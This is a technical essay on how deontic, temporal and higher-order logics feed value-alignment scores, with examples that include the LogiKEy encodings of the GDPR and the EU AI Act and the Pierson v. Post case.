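Adjusting the importance of properties works in some cases. If someone enters the same property twice, halving the importance of each copy restores the balance between that property and the others. A tautology should have importance 0, but this works only if the program divides by the sum of the importances instead of the number of properties.

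Merged properties are harder. Suppose the community wants $p \wedge q$ and $r$ to reproduce the scores that the three separate properties gave, and let $w$ and $v$ be the new importances:

- If only $r$ is true, the old score was 1/3, so $v/2 = 1/3$ and $v = 2/3$.
- If all three are true, the old score was 1, so $(w+v)/2 = 1$ and $w = 4/3$, which is already above the maximum importance of 1.
- If $p$ and $r$ are true but $q$ is not, the old score was 2/3. The new one is $v/2 = 1/3$.

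No choice of importances works, because $p \wedge q$ is false to the same degree whether one of its parts fails or both do, and weighting that degree cannot distinguish the two cases.

A graded "and" would keep some of the information, but Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no way of combining degrees can have three attractive features at once:

- If all the properties have the same degree, the result is that degree.
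- If all the properties have the same degree and one of them improves, the result improves.
- It makes no difference how the properties are grouped.

To see why, start with three properties of degree 1 and raise either one or two of them slightly, to $1+\varepsilon$. If grouping makes no difference, we can combine the equal properties first. If combining equal degrees also leaves the degree unchanged, both cases reduce to one property of degree 1 and one of degree $1+\varepsilon$, so they give the same result. But if each improvement counts, raising two properties should give a higher result than raising one. The framework's average leaves equal degrees unchanged and counts each improvement, so it must depend on grouping. For example, averaging 1 and 0 and then averaging the result with 1 gives 0.75, while averaging all three numbers at once gives about 0.67.

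The program can avoid this by passing on an importance along with each degree. If it averages $p$ and $q$ to get 0.5, and gives the pair importance 2 because it has two parts, the score is $(2 \times 0.5 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$, as before. But a conjunction can then be half satisfied although it is false, and $p \wedge p$ weighs twice as much as $p$. Varnai and Dimarogonas want equivalent formulas to have the same degree, which this scheme does not guarantee.

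Readjusting the importances also requires noticing that a new property adds nothing, which means testing whether the old ones entail it. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) describes such a test, in which a theorem prover checks whether a proposed norm is independent of the existing ones. The result depends on the logic. "Carla is not obliged both to go to the meeting and to stay away" is a theorem of SDL, so including it as a property would add nothing. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, it can be false, so it is a useful check on whether Carla's duties conflict.

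### One property above another

If a future version of the framework let one value property sit above another in the graph, "Nobody passes on a member's address without consent" could sit above the same rule for Ben. The program would need to test entailment before drawing the arrow between them, and the logics differ greatly in how hard that test is.

In propositional logic and SDL, a program can always finish the test, though known methods may take exponential time. In first-order logic, and in STIT logic with group operators and at least three agents, no program can settle every case. A framework that relied on such tests could guarantee a well-formed graph in some logics but not in others.

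Defeasible logics raise a further problem because new facts can remove conclusions. An arrow from norm 2 to the same rule for Ben would have to disappear when the ambulance arrived and come back afterwards. Entailment between a property in SDL and one in LTL is also undefined until someone translates both into a common logic.

### Ethical commitments in a logic

Several of these logics settle ethical questions, which a neutral language should not do. SDL's axiom D rules out conflicting duties. STIT logic with Horty's definition also rules them out, and implies that agents can fulfil all their duties. Many philosophers accept both principles, but others argue that real moral dilemmas exist, and a community could reasonably agree with them.

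Some logicians make this commitment openly. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) distinguishes norms from the obligations they produce. It allows norms to conflict but requires obligations to be consistent, so $Op$ and $O\neg p$ contradict each other. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) lets specific duties override general ones, but if a conflict has no resolution, every sentence of its deontic language follows.

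These choices affect scores. Suppose Carla, who made conflicting promises to Ana and Dev, goes to the meeting. One value property is that she keeps her duty to Ana, and another is that she keeps her duty to Dev.

- Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic allows both duties. She has kept one and violated the other, so she scores 0.5.
- SDL has no model in which she has both duties, so a program has nothing to evaluate.
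- With the update semantics, a program that checked deontic properties by deriving them could derive all of them. "Carla may burn down the hall" would get the highest degree, and so would "Carla may not burn down the hall".

Less obvious commitments concern how to handle uncertainty. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case and reject averaging because the possible situations need not be equally likely, whereas Cignarale's solution to the miners' puzzle uses the average. If a program has no information about whether Ana consented, the degree for "Ben had consent" would be 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. The choice of method reflects an attitude to risk, which a community may want to decide for itself.

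Propositional and first-order logic influence a value framework through what they leave out, although they look more neutral because they have no principles about duty. If the language handles permissions badly, a designer may have to turn norm 4, which permits sharing an address in an emergency, into a duty. The program will then record a violation when a helper keeps the address private, and the community will have a rule that sharing is compulsory without ever having discussed it.

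Osman and d'Inverno could answer that these commitments belong to the logics and not to their framework, which lets each community choose the logic it agrees with. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it means that a community has a reason to choose carefully, and the argument for neutrality was supposed to show that the choice didn't matter.

### The neutrality that survives

Once a community has fixed a list of properties and a degree for each on a common scale, the averaging does not depend on whether the degrees came from a first-order formula, a temporal monitor or a panel of judges. Two logics that give the same degrees for the same list therefore give the same score. This helps with software design, because programmers can write and test the averaging separately.

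However, a logic that supplied only an ordering of options would leave the alignment score undetermined. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) starts from rankings, on the assumption that people can say which of two options fits a value better even if they cannot put a number on it. Suppose plans A, B and C rank from worst to best for fairness and from best to worst for care. If the best plan for each value gets 1, the worst gets 0 and B gets 0.5 for both, all three plans average 0.5. But the rankings only require B's score to be somewhere between 0 and 1. B would come first if it got 0.9 for both values, and last if it got 0.1.

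To use the remaining neutrality, a designer has to record, along with each property's formula, whether the formula describes a state, a run or a set of runs; whether its degree measures a norm's existence or people's obedience to it; how the degree was put on the common scale; and what counts as one property. Another programmer could then replace the logic and check that the scores stay the same. If these details are missing, a change from 0.5 to 0.9999 might mean that Ben has stopped leaking addresses, or only that someone has rewritten norm 2.

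## Translating between logics and hosting several in one

If a program could translate every logic into one common language, a community might be able to write each norm in whichever logic suited it and let the program combine them, instead of choosing one logic for all of them. The translation is easy for SDL, at least.

### Worlds as individuals

SDL's models contain worlds, and first-order logic can quantify over anything, including worlds. Each atom becomes a predicate, so $S(w)$ means "Ben passes on Ana's address in world $w$" and $C(w)$ means "Ana has consented in $w$". Let $R(w,v)$ mean that $v$ is one of $w$'s ideal worlds. Then $O\varphi$, evaluated in $w$, becomes

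$$\forall v\,\big(R(w,v) \rightarrow \varphi(v)\big)$$

and norm 2 for Ben and Ana, $\neg c \rightarrow Fs$, becomes $\neg C(w) \rightarrow \forall v\,(R(w,v) \rightarrow \neg S(v))$. Axiom D needs an extra premise, $\forall w\,\exists v\,R(w,v)$, which gives every world an ideal world. A formula is a theorem of SDL exactly when this premise entails that its translation is true of every world.

*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* similarly translates deontic logic into description logic, a family of decidable languages for categories and the relations between their members. The operator $O$ becomes "everything related by $r$ is ...", and axiom D becomes a single statement that everything is related by $r$ to something. A prover called Hyper then does the reasoning. In one example, one hospital robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay pain medication. Of four ethical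 codes, only the one that forbids both acts guarantees the best outcome. The guarantee holds only in ideal worlds, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks its code.

The translation also shows what SDL leaves out. The first-order formula $R(w,w)$ means that $w$ is one of its own ideal worlds, so nobody in $w$ breaks any of its norms. SDL can state that Ben has broken a particular norm, with $Fs \wedge s$, but it has no formula for "nobody has broken any norm". To see why, compare two models in which the same atoms are true in every world:

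- In one model, there is a single world, which is its own ideal world.
- In the other, there are two worlds, and the only ideal world of each is the other one.

Every SDL formula has the same truth value in all three worlds, but $R(w,w)$ is true in the first model and false in the second.

Johan van Benthem proved in the 1970s that this inability to tell some worlds apart is the only difference between modal formulas and first-order ones. Two worlds are *bisimilar* if we can pair up worlds, starting with these two, so that paired worlds agree on all atoms and each ideal world of either is paired with an ideal world of the other. By van Benthem's theorem, a first-order formula about a single world is equivalent to the translation of some modal formula exactly when it has the same truth value at any two bisimilar worlds.

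Defeasible logics are hard to translate this way. First-order entailment is monotonic, so if a program translates each premise and each conclusion separately, adding the premise that there is an emergency can never cancel the prohibition on sharing. DeoTEL's translation into LTL succeeds because it works on a whole set of norms at once, so adding an exception requires translating the set again.

### Duties as ways to avoid a violation

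In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to define obligation in terms of necessity. Let $v$ stand for "a violation has occurred" and $\Box$ for "necessarily". In Anderson's version,

$$O\varphi \;=\; \Box(\neg\varphi \rightarrow v)$$

so φ is obligatory if its absence necessarily involves a violation. Kanger used an atom for "all norms are met" instead, which comes to the same thing. The only new assumption is that violations are avoidable, $\neg\Box v$. SDL's principles then follow:

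- *K*: Suppose $O(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$ and $O\varphi$, and consider any possible world where ψ is false. If φ is false there, $v$ is true because φ was obligatory. If φ is true there, φ → ψ is false, so $v$ is true again. Hence $O\psi$.
- *D*: If φ and ¬φ were both obligatory, $v$ would be true whether or not φ was, so violations would be unavoidable.
- *Necessitation*: If φ is a theorem, it is never false, so $\neg\varphi \rightarrow v$ is true in every world.

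If $\Box$ obeys only the basic laws of modal logic, the formulas about obligation that we can prove are exactly the theorems of SDL, since the possible worlds without a violation serve as the ideal worlds. If we also assume that whatever is necessary is true, we get an extra theorem, $O(O\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)$, which means that people ought to fulfil their obligations.

The definition supplies the missing statement, because $\neg v$ means that nobody has broken any norm. But SDL's puzzles remain. Anyone who neither mails nor burns the letter has not mailed it, so the duty to mail it still implies Ross's duty to mail it or burn it. Norm 3 still adds nothing to norm 2, because if leaking Ana's address necessarily involves a violation, so does leaking it and staying silent, and telling her cannot make $v$ false again. It helps to use a separate atom for each norm, with $v_2$ for a breach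 of norm 2 and $v_3$ for a breach of norm 3, since Ben can then still avoid $v_3$ after the leak by telling Ana.

Anderson read $v$ as a sanction, but this doesn't reduce duties to plain facts. If $v$ means "someone is punished", many real duties disappear, because people often break norms without being punished. If it means "someone has done wrong", it already presupposes the norms.

### Higher-order logic as a host

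Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, propose to host many logics in one. Their framework, LogiKEy, has four layers:

- *Meta-logic*: higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. This layer normally stays fixed.
- *Object logics*: SDL or any other logic that a designer defines inside HOL.
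- *Domain theories*: a body of law or ethics, written in an object logic.
- *Applications*: particular cases.

If a case causes problems, the designer may go back and change the theory, or even the logic. The designer works in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. It comes with automatic provers and with Nitpick, which searches for models and counterexamples.

In LogiKEy, a proposition is a function that takes a world and returns true or false. HOL writes functions with λ, so $\lambda w.\,\neg\varphi(w)$ is the function that takes a world $w$ and returns true if φ is false there. The obligation operator takes one line:

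$$O \;=\; \lambda\varphi.\,\lambda w.\,\forall v\,\big(R(w,v) \rightarrow \varphi(v)\big)$$

This is the first-order translation again, except that it is now a definition inside the host. Users write $O\varphi$, and the prover unfolds it out of sight. Adding the premise that every world has an ideal world gives SDL. Hansson's conditional duties need only a slightly longer line, with $v \succeq u$ for "$v$ is at least as good as $u$":

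$$O(\psi/\varphi) \;=\; \lambda w.\,\forall v\,\Big(\big(\varphi(v) \wedge \forall u\,(\varphi(u) \rightarrow v \succeq u)\big) \rightarrow \psi(v)\Big)$$

The complete encoding of system E, Lennart Åqvist's logic of conditional duties in Hansson's style, takes about 30 lines, including quantifiers over people.

Benzmüller and colleagues tested both logics on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they have not, they must erase it. A customer agreement adds that a company must keep data it has processed lawfully. In the example, a company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. This is the same situation as Ben's, with erasing the data in place of telling Ana. In SDL, Nitpick found no model, a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and a duty to kill someone called Mary also followed. The version in system E had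 none of these problems. Benzmüller and colleagues grant that nobody needs a prover to see that system E can handle such cases in principle, but the experiment shows that the encoding also works in practice, with quantifiers included.

Hosting a logic can also expose mistakes in the logic itself. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) recall that Kirchner's encoding of a large metaphysical system revealed that a known paradox had returned unnoticed.

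### One fox, two rulings

LogiKEy's most direct application to values is an encoding of a theory by the legal philosopher Bertram Lomfeld. He worked on the encoding with two computer scientists. The theory has four basic values in two opposed pairs, freedom against security and utility against equality. Eight legal principles combine these values. For example, "stability" combines security with utility, and "responsibility" combines freedom with equality. A legal rule states that one principle outweighs another in certain circumstances.

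They chose a modal logic of preference as their object logic. It ranks worlds and offers eight ways to turn that ranking into a ranking of principles. One requires every world of the preferred kind to be better than every world of the other kind, while another requires only that for each world of the other kind, some world of the preferred kind is better. Only four of the eight met the minimal conditions they had set for combining principles, and they picked one after many experiments. Using Nitpick, they also found counterexamples to a few claims in the article that had introduced the logic.

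They then formalised two American property cases. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. The encoded rule is that when someone takes a wild animal, the stability that comes from physical possession outweighs the other party's mere will to possess it. The provers derived a ruling for Pierson from this rule and the facts.

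They also derived a ruling for Post from different assumptions. One is that a fox no longer roams free while a professional hunter is vigorously pursuing it, so the rule about wild animals does not apply. Another is a new rule that will and efficiency together outweigh stability, because hunters benefit the public by killing foxes that damage farms.

The other case, *Conti v. ASPCA*, was about a parrot that escaped from an animal charity. Conti caught the parrot, and the charity reclaimed it. For domestic animals, the owner's responsibility and reliance on ownership outweigh the finder's possession. The provers derived the court's ruling for the charity. In both cases, Nitpick confirmed that the assumptions were consistent.

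So the provers showed that each ruling follows from its assumptions, but not which assumptions a court should accept. They also didn't predict the outcomes in any strong sense, because the team repeatedly adjusted its definition of "promotes a value" while working on these same cases, until the results seemed right. A fair test would use cases not used in the adjustments.

The rules also use the ordinary arrow, so one rule cannot override another. This may be why Post's side has to deny that the fox was roaming free instead of claiming an exception. The theory ranks principles without giving them numbers, so it produces rulings but no degrees of satisfaction for an alignment score.

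### What the host costs

HOL is undecidable, like first-order logic. Benzmüller (2025) explains in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* that, because of a result by Kurt Gödel, HOL also has no sound proof system that can derive every formula true in all its standard models. The usual remedy is to admit a wider class of models, called Henkin models, for which complete proof systems exist.

HOL's undecidability matters less for simple logics such as SDL, whose formulas translate into a part of HOL where a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. Isabelle/HOL can pass such problems to specialised solvers.

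Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found that richer logics are more troublesome. The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its rules contain duties and permissions, duties that follow violations, duties of particular agents, beliefs, times, exceptions and matters of degree. A single sentence can combine several of these. For example, providers who have reason to *consider* that a high-risk system breaks the rules must *immediately* correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

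Lawniczak encoded the Act's list of prohibited practices in SDL, and the tools reasoned with it correctly. A logic that uses José Carmo and Andrew Jones's ideal and actual duties handled selected duties that arise after a violation. For duties of particular agents, Lawniczak encoded van Berkel and Lyon's temporal STIT logic, but Nitpick could not find a model of it. The provers confirmed most of the logic's axioms and refuted none, so it is probably consistent but has only infinite models, which Nitpick cannot produce.

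Lawniczak then tried adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. For one version, Nitpick found models with at most two worlds. For the other, more flexible version, it found only models with a single world. Nobody can violate a duty in such a model, because the world where people do wrong would also have to be the world where they do right.

An encoding also has to be *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in the encoding exactly when it is valid in the original logic. If the definition of $O$ contained a mistake, the prover would derive wrong duties even though its proofs were correct. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre treat faithfulness as a main criterion of success. The encoding of system E has been proved faithful, but only on paper.

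In recent work, a computer checks this step too. The definitions above are *shallow* embeddings, which replace each formula with the function it expresses. A *deep* embedding keeps formulas as data, so we can also use HOL to reason about their syntax. Benzmüller's 2025 paper defines both kinds of embedding for propositional modal logic and uses Isabelle/HOL to prove, largely automatically, that they agree.

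*First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extends the method to quantifiers. Its simplest shallow embedding numbers the variables 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they cannot refer to every individual if there are more individuals than whole numbers. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this with a computer-verified proof of a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which states that every model contains a countable model that makes the same formulas true. They assume that the same individuals exist in every world. A community could therefore represent an ideal world in which Dev has left the group, but not one in which Dev was never born.

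A host also brings assumptions that users may not notice. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto warn that some mathematical libraries define $1/0$ as 0 because it is convenient for functions always to have a value. Suppose a community writes norm 1 as "the ratio of requests to offers is at most 1", and Dev has made six requests and no offers. If the library sets every division by zero to 0, Dev's ratio is 0, the lowest possible, and the prover will show that Dev complies with the norm despite having offered nothing. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto would allow such conventions but want them kept visible and open to revision.

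LogiKEy's developers also defend higher-order logic (HOL) as a practical choice rather than the one correct foundation, because it has a well-understood meaning and good automatic tools. They think the object logic should remain "a negotiable parameter". This makes it easier to switch logics, but people still have to decide which one to use. In the GDPR example, a company that stopped at standard deontic logic (SDL) would have fared badly, and LogiKEy would have run SDL without a warning if nobody had tested for consistency.

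### What any logic must provide

Instead of building a host, one can state what a logic must provide for a method to work with it. Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall did this for software specification, where the number of competing logics was growing quickly. They called their general notion of a logic an *institution*. It has four parts:

- vocabularies, and ways of translating one vocabulary into another;
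- a set of sentences for each vocabulary;
- a collection of models for each vocabulary;
- a relation that specifies which sentences are true in which models.

The parts have to satisfy one condition, that truth does not depend on notation. Let σ translate an old vocabulary into a new one, let $M$ be a model for the new vocabulary, and let $M|_\sigma$ be the same model described in the old one. Then for every old sentence φ,

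$$M \models \sigma(\varphi) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad M|_\sigma \models \varphi$$

where ⊨ means "makes true". Suppose the community renames *shared* to *disclosed* and adds an atom *emergency*. The sentence *disclosed* → *consent* has to be true in a new model exactly when *shared* → *consent* is true in the old description of it.

Propositional, first-order, deontic and temporal logics all fit the definition of an institution, which does not require connectives, proof rules or decidability. But the designer has to specify what counts as a model, such as a single run or a whole set of runs, and a value framework needs the same information to interpret a score. Each sentence is either true or false in a model, so an institution does not supply degrees of satisfaction. Entailment means truth in every model of the premises, which makes it monotonic, so default logic does not fit without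 changes.

De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2024), in *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics*, ask what input/output logic needs from the logic underneath it. They keep norms as pairs $(a,x)$ but replace classical propositional logic with a much wider class. The base logic needs formulas built from atoms and an entailment relation with these properties:

1. Premises entail themselves.
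2. Adding premises never removes a conclusion.
3. Whatever follows from conclusions of the premises also follows from the premises.
4. If two formulas entail each other, swapping one for the other inside a longer formula gives a formula equivalent to the original.

Logics with the last property are called *selfextensional*. SDL is selfextensional if "entails" means that the conclusion is true in every *world* where the premises are true, but not if it means that the conclusion is true throughout every *model* where the premises are true throughout. In the second sense, $s$ and $s \wedge Os$ entail each other, since a formula that is true in all worlds is true in all ideal ones, but their negations are not equivalent.

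Some rules for deriving norms work only if the base logic has certain connectives. Combining two duties into one requires "and", and reasoning by cases requires "or". Two other rules work in every base logic: a norm still applies under any condition that entails its original condition, and whatever follows from a duty is also a duty.

| | Institutions | Input/output logic on a general base |
|---|---|---|
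| Must the logic have models? | yes | no, entailment is enough |
| Where are the norms? | among the sentences | in pairs outside the base logic |
| Does it cover first-order logic? | yes | not directly, since formulas come from propositional atoms |
| Does it cover defeasible entailment? | not as it stands | not in the base logic |

*Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, represents the outputs as modal operators, which can occur inside formulas. This may make it easier to apply "not" or "believes that" to an obligation, which is hard when the norms stay outside the logic.

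A base logic other than classical logic can be useful when records contradict each other. Suppose the app's records state both that Ana consented and that she didn't. In classical logic this contradiction entails everything, so the condition of every norm is met, including norms about fires and medical emergencies. In De Morgan logic, which also qualifies as a base, a contradiction doesn't entail everything, so the records about Ana's consent don't trigger norms about fires.

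But no choice of base logic makes norm 4 an exception to norm 2. "Ana has not consented and there is an emergency" entails "Ana has not consented" in any logic with an ordinary "and". The prohibition therefore still applies in the emergency, and the community has to handle the exception in the rules for norms.

Two base logics that meet every requirement can still lead to different conclusions about what someone must do. Suppose Ben must log a disclosure if Ana consented, and must also log it if she didn't. Reasoning by cases gives him a duty to log it if she either did or didn't consent. In classical logic that condition is always true, so Ben must log the disclosure now. In intuitionistic logic an "or" statement holds only when there is a proof of one side, so the duty does not arise until somebody finds out whether Ana consented.
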